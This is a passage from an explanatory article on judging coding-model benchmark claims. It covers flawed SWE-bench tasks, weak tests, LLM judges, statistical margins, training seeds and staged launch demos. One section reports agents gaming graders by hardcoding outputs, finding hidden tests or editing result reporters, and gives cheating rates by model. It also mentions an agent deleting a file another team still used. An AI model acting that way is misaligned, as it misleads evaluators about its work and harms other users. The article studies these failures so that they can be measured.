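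The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimates. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a smaller check that is more favourable to the benchmark. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue.

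These results are compatible because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct answer, while METR, a group that evaluates AI models, checked whether they had rejected one. A model can also fail a flawed task by writing a bad patch, so its results probably include fewer false rejections than there are flawed tasks.

Flawed tasks matter most when scores are high. A model that solved none of the 82 flawed tasks but all of the other 418 would score 83.6%. The best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%, so a lead of a point or two between top models could depend on which one passed more of the flawed tasks.

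### Wrong answers that pass the tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and regraded old submissions to find out how many accepted patches were wrong. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that each fix affected but the existing tests never ran. They then deliberately generated subtly wrong patches, kept those that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

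The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about one in five. The top five entries on the leaderboard changed places:

| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Rank among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
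| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

Under the stronger tests, TRAE went from 1.4 points ahead of live-SWE-agent to 3.2 points behind. The old and new rankings of all 30 agents still had a correlation of 0.82, so the agents that changed places were mostly ones with close scores.

Stronger tests can be unfair. Yu and colleagues checked their added tests by hand, found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that required details of the human fix, and corrected those tests. Even with those tasks excluded, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches. Some of the remaining tests are debatable. In one task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies the password as a number. The human fix handled that case, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention it. OpenAI's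 reviewers might have called that test too wide.

Other studies also found that passing patches can be wrong, though their estimates of how often vary. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and repaired the software that reads the test results, which changed 11 of 45 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Its tests lowered the score of the leading agent in the table by only one point. The estimate depends heavily on how hard testers look for faults. They should also check changes beyond the requested fix, because in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong had faults in such changes.

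### Where SWE-bench Pro stands

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automated filter flagged as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

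*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

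The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks, where a model may have passed with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or a remembered answer. A reported three-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, although a 20-point lead is harder to attribute to broken tasks.

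A benchmark with harder tasks doesn't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why the errors may favour one model

Grading errors can distort the margin between two models as well as their scores. In the leaderboard table above, the stronger tests lowered one agent's score by 16.6 points and another's by 12.0. Vendors sometimes call a flawed benchmark fair because every model took the same test, but the margin would be right only if the grader's errors raised both scores equally.

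Training is one reason for such differences. If the tests used in reinforcement learning are as weak as the benchmark's, the model can learn to fix only the obvious case and still pass the benchmark. A frontier model may have had the same kind of training, so weak tests could favour either model. But if a vendor builds its training tasks and its benchmark in the same way, the advantage will probably go to its own model.

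False rejections can also affect one model more than the other. Suppose the tests for ten of Alder's 100 tasks accept only one function name, which the request doesn't give. Heron, which was trained on Alder's code, guesses the name in six of those tasks, while Summit guesses it in one. That alone gives Heron a five-point lead, even if both models wrote correct code for all ten tasks. Some of that lead is useful to Alder's engineers, who want new functions to follow the house style, but none of it is useful to another company.

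On public benchmarks, memory can do the same job as house style, as it did when GPT-5.2 recalled the edit_only setting.

### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

A model can also exploit a grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, Heron could pass the visible test for split_bill with a line that returns 300, 300 and 300 whenever three guests share 900 cents. A hidden test would catch this, but not an agent that found the hidden tests or edited the program that reports the results.

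Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are the shares of runs in which the agent cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
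| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

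Subtracting these rates from a coding score would be a mistake, because some of the cheating has nothing to do with a grader. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. But the rates differ enough between models that cheating could create a lead. If two models each solve 45% of the tasks honestly and one passes another 5% by cheating, that model scores five points higher.

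Cheating by the open models matters because vendors often start from them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Moonshot's models among the worst performers, and both Cursor and Cognition have used Moonshot models as a base. Further training could increase the cheating or remove it, so a vendor should measure cheating in the fine-tuned model rather than assume that it matches the base.

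The wording of the task also affects how much models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. Two models may therefore cheat different amounts if the harness tells one to make the tests pass and the other to fix the bug.

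Shortcuts are difficult to catch afterwards, and Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can record whether an agent took one. This reliably measures how often agents take the planted shortcuts, though they may find others.

### Using a model as the judge

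Tests can't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, and some tasks have too many valid answers for fixed tests. In these cases, evaluators often use a language model to grade the work.

When a model judges a fine-tuned model against a frontier model, it may favour answers from its own model family, longer answers, or answers in a style like its own. If Alder trained Heron on answers from models made by Summit's developer, a judge from that family may score Heron's style as highly as Summit's. A judge from a third family is safer, and agreement between two judges from different families is safer still.

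An evaluator can test whether the judge prefers longer answers by adding harmless comments to some of them and checking whether their grades rise. To reduce the effect of style, the evaluator can run both models' code through the same formatter and remove the models' summaries of their work. If the judge compares two answers side by side, the evaluator should hide the models' names and show every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A win counts only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise the pair is a tie.

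The judge also needs calibrating on answers of known quality. Lu and colleagues built some for FrontierCode. Each task's author wrote a deliberately bad solution that tried to earn a passing grade, and a valid solution that differed from the reference. The grading needed work if the bad solution passed or the valid one failed. Task authors also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as intended.

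An evaluator who has enough answers already known to be good or bad can correct the judge's approval rate. Suppose a judge approves 95% of good answers and 25% of bad ones. If p is the share of Heron's answers that are good, the judge will approve 0.95p + 0.25(1 − p) of Heron's answers. An approval rate of 60% means p is (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25), or 50%.

The judge has to be calibrated separately for each model. Suppose it approves 55% of Summit's answers, five points fewer than Heron's, but is better at spotting Summit's mistakes than Heron's. If it approves 95% of Summit's good answers and only 10% of its bad ones, Summit's true share of good answers is (0.55 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 53%, which puts it ahead of Heron.

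Checking automated reviews against human judgment matters most for faults that are easy to overlook. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, weak tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's agent review. To estimate how many cases its automated cheating monitor missed, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked it against examples people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

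### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. To measure how often this happens, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. Of those patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34%, for example, into 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged,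 even allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring project standards, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with nearly the same number of patches (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

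METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt and, unlike most human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run.

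FrontierCode tries to put maintainers' standards into a grader that can run without them. An answer must meet its blocking criteria, which can cover speed or the number of files changed as well as correct behaviour. The grader uses tests for whatever they can check. If an answer uses a different function name from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which would have kept correct answers from failing in the get_annotation task. If the model being graded writes its own tests, they must fail when the grader runs them on the unrepaired code.

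One of its tasks shows how strict this is. The model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. A blocking criterion rules this out, so the answer scores zero.

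One maintainer could reasonably insist on that, while another could merge the change and tidy it up in a minute. FrontierCode 2.0 is stricter still, with 43% more blocking criteria, according to Cognition. They include requirements the request doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug wherever else it occurs. For a team that wants to merge an agent's work with little editing, this standard is a better guide than ordinary tests. A team that edits everything may learn more from a score for correct behaviour alone.

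### Checking a margin by reading answers

A buyer with access to the graded answers can estimate both kinds of grading error in a day or two. For each model, the buyer picks 30 to 50 answers at random, half from those that passed and half from those that failed. The buyer then removes the models' names, hides the grades and mixes the answers together, adding a few human-written fixes to show how strict the reviewers are. A programmer who knows the code decides whether each answer does what was requested, running it where necessary. A second programmer should review some of the same answers.

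Say Heron passed 110 of 200 tasks and Summit passed 100, a lead of five points. The readers go through 50 answers from each:

| | Heron | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 200 | 110 (55%) | 100 (50%) |
| Wrong answers among 25 passes | 5 | 4 |
| Correct answers among 25 failures | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected number solved | 88 (44%) | 88 (44%) |

A fifth of Heron's passes were wrong, so about 88 of its 110 were right, and the readers found no correct answers among the failures they read. For Summit, 21 of the 25 passes they read were right, which suggests that 84 of its 100 passes were. One of the 25 failures they read was also right, which suggests another four correct answers among its 100 failures. That brings Summit's estimated total to 88, the same as Heron's, so Heron no longer leads.

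The readers found only one more false acceptance for Heron and one more false rejection for Summit. The corrected scores show that grading errors could account for the whole lead, but they don't prove that the models are equal. They are rough because each answer the readers checked stands for about four tasks, or two percentage points. Before repeating Alder's claim, the buyer should read more answers, starting with the tasks that one model passed and the other failed.

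## How many tasks and runs the margin needs

Heron's 2.5-point lead over Summit is a difference of three tasks out of 120, with one run of each model. Even if every grade is right, a lead that small could be luck. Summit might have come out ahead if Alder's engineers had picked 120 other tasks. Both models' outputs are also partly random, so either model might solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Alder also trained Heron only once, with the examples in one random order, and another order would have produced a slightly different model.

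A buyer has to allow for the choice of tasks and the randomness within runs, because the buyer's work will involve different tasks and new runs. Randomness in training matters when the vendor claims its training method works, or when the buyer expects a newly trained model.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With one run per task, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks at a 50% pass rate, that is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

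SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, based on 100 tasks. Cognition says it ran each model three times on each task. If three runs of one task were as informative as single runs of three different tasks, each score would rest on 300 results and have a standard error of 2.9 points. If the three runs always gave the same result, the standard error would be 5 points, the same as with one run per task. The actual standard error is somewhere between these approximate figures. Both are probably a little high, because they come from the formula for pass-or-fail results, which gives the largest error possible for scores between 0 and 1. FrontierCode also gives partial marks to answers that meet its essential conditions.

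The gap between two scores has its own standard error. For models that took different tests, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which here would be 4.1 to 7.1 points. SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 took the same test, which allows a more precise comparison.

### Comparing the models task by task

Two models usually get the same result on most tasks, because some are easy for both and others are too hard for both. Only the discordant tasks, which one model solves and the other doesn't, help show which model is better.

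Suppose Heron and Summit each attempt 100 tasks once. Heron solves 15 that Summit fails, Summit solves 5 that Heron fails, and they agree on the other 80. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 discordant tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

> p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,5)] / 2²⁰ = 0.041

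This is the exact McNemar test. The p-value is the chance of seeing such a split between equal models, not the chance that the models are equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, but a p-value of 0.06 is almost as strong evidence as one of 0.04.

| Only Heron solved | Only Summit solved | Heron's lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 tasks | 0.002 |
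| 15 | 5 | 10 tasks | 0.04 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 tasks | 0.20 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 tasks | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 tasks | 0.25 |

A ten-task lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models disagree. Alder's actual lead of three tasks is weak evidence however often they disagree, because p would be 0.25 even if Summit solved nothing that Heron missed. With one run per task, no lead of five tasks or fewer can reach significance, since even a split of five to none gives p = 0.06. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a single-run lead can therefore reach significance only if it is at least six tasks, or 6.7 points.

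Readers with only the total scores can't count discordant tasks, but they can estimate the standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that this error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. For SWE-2 and Fable 5.1, this suggests an error of about 5 points with one run per task, which three runs could lower to 2.9 at best. Even then, the 95% interval would range from SWE-2 being 7 points worse to 5 points better. The scores were within one point of each other, as Cognition said, but the test couldn't show that the models' true performance was that close.

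SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than its base model on the same 100 tasks. That gain would also be uncertain on its own, but SWE-2 gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on all four benchmarks in Cognition's launch table, which would rarely happen by chance.

When a vendor has run each task several times, the simplest method is to average each model's runs on each task and treat the difference between the two averages as one observation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference on a task and n is the number of tasks. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) follows this rule, so its three runs of 175 programming tasks count as 175 observations, not 525.

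### Tasks needed to detect a real difference

A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. A test's power is its chance of detecting such an improvement, and statisticians often aim for 80%.

In a comparison with one run each, a task contributes +1 if only Heron solves it, −1 if only Summit does, and 0 otherwise. If q is the share of discordant tasks and d is the true difference between the models, the variance of these contributions is q − d². For small differences, this is close to q, so the standard error of the measured difference is about √(q/n). To reach p < 0.05 in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

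> n = 7.84 × q / d²

With 20% discordant tasks and a true difference of 3 points, n is 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 tasks.

| True difference | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

A discordant share of 20% is realistic. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web development tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran them twice. Two different models will usually disagree on more tasks than that. Wang's rule implies about 25% for models that solve half the tasks.

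Few coding benchmarks have 1,740 tasks. If 20% of tasks are discordant and each model runs once per task, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are enough to reliably detect differences of 5.6 points or more, and 100 tasks are enough for differences of about 12.5 points or more. If Heron were 3 points better than Summit, a test with 100 tasks would give a significant result only about one time in ten, so finding "no significant difference" on such a test is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

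Claims of equal quality at a lower price need even more tasks. If two models are equally good, a vendor would need about 3,900 tasks, by the same formula, to show that the cheaper one is at most two points worse. With a tolerance of five points, the vendor would need about 630.

### How much the same model varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of variation between runs on a coding benchmark in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested twelve configurations (three open models, each in two harnesses at two settings) and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was usually about 1.5 points.

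A small difference early in a run can decide the result. In one task, a model had to add a feature to the part of Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Scores vary much more from run to run for some models than for others. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three full runs of recent models building 32 web applications. The standard deviation was 0.4 points for Fable 5 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.8, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

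Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about 9 runs of each model to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks and don't allow for the chance that another 500 would have favoured the other model.

### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Evaluators often try to remove this variation by fixing the model's random choices. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so reusing a seed should reproduce the same picks if the probabilities stay the same.

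On hosted models, the probabilities do change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to servers processing several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the chip rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

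Engineers can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that gives repeatable results but runs about 34% slower on average. Customers of a hosted model usually can't turn on such a mode, and providers change their models. According to Cohere's developer documentation on *predictable outputs*, updates may invalidate a seed.

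A repeatable run is still only one sample. If Heron scores 50% with seed 42, running it again with seed 42 only confirms that the software works. Seed 43 might give 47%. A fixed seed is useful for finding bugs and letting others check a published result, but estimating the model's usual performance requires several seeds. Giving two models the same seed doesn't make the comparison fairer, because they assign different probabilities and will produce different outputs.

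Setting the temperature to zero can also change which model wins. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-Preview, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, in the harness used for its training. At each model's recommended temperature, the fine-tuned model scored 34.4% and the base model scored 23.9%. At temperature zero, the fine-tuned model scored 19.2% and the base model scored 22.3%, and the runs were no more consistent. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation.

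### More runs or more tasks

Extra runs reduce only part of the error. With R runs on each of n tasks, the variance of a score is

> (V_task + V_run / R) / n

V_task measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the model, and V_run measures how much its results vary on the same task. More tasks shrink both terms, while more runs per task shrink only the V_run term.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, so repeating them added little information. For the median model, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the 95% interval by only 14%. Treating the 495 runs as separate problems would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15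 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

Wang found that repeated runs help much more when comparing two models. Much of the variation in task difficulty affects both models equally and cancels out in a paired comparison, so most of the remaining error comes from the runs. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a paired comparison could detect a difference of about 8 points with one run per model, and 2 to 4 points when many runs were averaged.

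These results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues studied the error in a single model's score, on short problems and at a low temperature. Agents working on longer tasks may vary more between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats with one mid-range model gave mixed results in 16 of 32 test scenarios. Repeated runs are therefore most useful on long tasks when the models are similar, as a fine-tuned model and its base usually are. More runs still can't show how the models would do on tasks outside the test.

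Real-SWE is an extreme case, with only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness on each task eight times, for 640 runs. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs, or 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra in 27, or 33.8%. The standard error of Fable's score would be 5.4 points if its 80 runs were independent, and 15.4 points if all eight runs of each task had the same result. A single task that one model always solves and the other never does changes the gap between them by ten points, twice the published difference. Replacing one task could therefore reverse the order of the top two models.

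Specific Labs could run each task 800 times and learn almost exactly how the models do on those ten tasks, but it would learn little more about how they would do on an eleventh. Repeating runs on a few tasks still makes some sense, because licensing private code and preparing a task cost far more than another run. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per task was the best use of a budget on their benchmark if a new task cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

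Published intervals often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For example, Epoch AI lists results from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve that is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-Preview. Each configuration attempts each of 113 tasks four times, and the leaderboard's interval covers only the variation between runs. Two models whose intervals don't overlap may still rank in the opposite order on a different set of tasks.

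### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas so far assume that each task provides separate evidence. Tasks from one repository aren't fully separate, because they share a language, a framework and conventions. A model that knows the project well has an advantage on all of them.

If every repository supplies m tasks, the test is worth about

> n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks, where ρ is the correlation between results within a repository. Suppose Alder's 120 tasks come from 12 repositories with ten tasks each, and ρ is 0.2. The test is then worth 120/2.8, or about 43 tasks. In a paired comparison, ρ describes how much one model's advantage over the other depends on the repository.

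Clustering can have a large effect on the standard error. Miller analysed a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. SWE-bench Verified is also heavily clustered, with 231 of its 500 tasks coming from Django, according to *SERA* (2026), which introduces a family of coding models.

In the same work, a model trained on 8,000 Django examples solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 45.6% for a version trained on 10,000 general examples. Django makes up 46% of the benchmark, so an advantage of that size would add three points to the total score even if the two models were equal on every other project.

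A benchmark with more repositories is better evidence for a company that doesn't use Django. DeepSWE has less than a quarter as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified, but they come from 91 repositories. Evaluators with only a few repositories should calculate the margin within each one. A lead that appears in nine of twelve repositories is more convincing than the same lead from one large project.

### The luck of a training run

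Fine-tuning also uses a random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and sometimes the starting values of the weights that training adds. A vendor that trains only once can't tell whether another seed would have produced an equally good model.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending weeks improving the data for a model that reasons in Greek and interpreting each change in its score. They then trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs of each version.

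Results from training for code are often steadier. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning with three seeds gave standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) taught models a programming library and repeated the whole process, from generating data to training, four times. One model averaged 47.8%, up from 23.4% before training, and no standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points, so luck can't explain the gain.

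But results for code can also vary widely. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested AI agents that design the training of small models. With training designed by OpenAI's Codex, a model averaged 63.9% on code over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, while the base model scored 65.0%. With only one training run, the same method could easily have looked like a clear success or failure.

A buyer of Heron gets the same checkpoint that Alder tested, including the effects of any good or bad luck in its training. But if Alder claims that its training method adds 7.5 points, or offers to train a new model on the buyer's code, it needs results from at least three training runs, and more if those results differ much.

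### Reporting the best of several results

Reporting only the best score from several checkpoints can create a large false lead. Suppose Alder has ten equally good checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is 5 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best checkpoint will score about 57.7% on average. The chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 55% is 87%, and the chance that at least one reaches 60% is 25%. If Summit is equally good and Alder tests it once, Alder will on average report a false lead of nearly eight points.

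That example exaggerates the variation, because real models solve some tasks every time and others never. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. The best of ten equal checkpoints would then have a false lead of about five points, still twice Heron's margin over Summit.

A vendor can sensibly choose the best checkpoint if it uses one set of tasks to choose and another to report the score. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the final checkpoint from the training that Claude Code designed averaged 70.5% on code, while the checkpoints picked for their results on separate proxy tasks averaged 71.9%. *MLToolBench* (2026) avoids the problem more simply by reporting the last checkpoint from each of three training runs. A vendor with no spare tasks should at least run the chosen checkpoint again and report only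 the new runs. This removes the luck of the original runs, but not any advantage the checkpoint has on those particular tasks.

The same problem arises with prompts, seeds and repeated runs. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs, but its best run scored 26.4%, so publishing only that run would have raised the reported score by 2.5 points.

Even a vendor that tests only one version of its model can get a significant lead by chance if it runs enough benchmarks. If two models are equally good and the vendor compares them on ten independent benchmarks, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant lead for the vendor's model. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's method to every comparison made. Under this method,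 the smallest of ten p-values has to be below 0.005 to count as significant. Outsiders can make this correction only if the vendor says how many benchmarks it ran, including the ones it left off the launch page.

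## What a launch demonstration can show

Most launch announcements include a demonstration as well as scores, often a video in which the model builds an app or fixes a bug. If the video is genuine, it shows that the model did that task at least once in that setup. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, what else it can do, or whether a rival would have done just as well.

A single success is weak evidence that "Heron beats Summit", because that claim is about how often each model succeeds. One success does show that a task is possible, and sometimes that is enough, since a model that usually fails can still be useful if wrong answers are easy to spot and another attempt costs a few cents.

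### The arithmetic of a good take

Suppose Heron solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time and Alder films five attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so Alder has an 83% chance of getting at least one success to publish. This table gives the same calculation for other success rates:

| True success rate | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
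|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

If Alder commits to publishing a single attempt whatever happens, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is twice as likely to produce a success as one that succeeds 30% of the time. If Alder instead publishes the best of five attempts, which is like picking the luckiest checkpoint, the stronger model is only 1.2 times as likely to produce a success, so the video hardly helps a viewer tell the two apart.

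Five successes out of five are much stronger evidence, provided that Alder made only those five attempts. A model with success rate p succeeds all five times with probability p⁵, which is below 5% for any p under about 0.55. The result therefore puts Heron's success rate above about 55% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the video, or to a single task if all five attempts were at the same one.

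A demonstration in which the rival model fails is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can often find such a case even when the two models are equally good. Suppose Alder's fine-tuned model, Heron, and the frontier model, Summit, each solve half of all tasks, and one model's success on a task doesn't change the other's chance of success. If each model gets one run per task, Heron succeeds and Summit fails on a quarter of the tasks. If Alder tries ten tasks, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one such case to put on its launch page, and the same chance of finding at least one where Summit succeeds and Heron fails.

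### How vendors can improve a demonstration

| What the vendor does | Signs of it |
|---|---|
| Chooses a task that suits the model | No explanation of where the task came from |
| Chooses the best run | No count of attempts, and a log of one run or none |
| Adds human help | A missing or partial prompt, or files that change without a matching command in the log |
| Cuts or speeds up the video | Clocks and timestamps that jump |
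| Gives the rival a weak prompt | A rival's prompt that is missing, shorter, or lacks files the other model received |
| Picks a task close to the training data | Near-identical solutions in public code, or a model that fails after a small change to the request |

Some of this is ordinary promotion. Companies pick impressive examples and shorten long runs because few people would watch a model read files for six hours. It becomes misleading when a company presents the example as typical or misrepresents what the model did.

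### Devin's freelance job

Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Wu wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024) that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, "and it could do those too!" In the demonstration video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, then compiles a report.

A month later, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs compared the video with the original job posting. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises what it and other critics found. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting, which didn't mention these instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin fixed an error, but in a file it had created itself. Devin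 took many hours, while the host of Internet of Bugs did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes.

The words "road damage" were also visible in the site's search box, so Cognition had probably looked for a particular kind of job, which 80 Level notes isn't unusual in promotional material. Changing the request is a more serious problem, because a video of Devin doing a different task can't show that it could do the client's job. I'm less concerned about the slow pace, since an agent that works unattended overnight can still save an engineer time.

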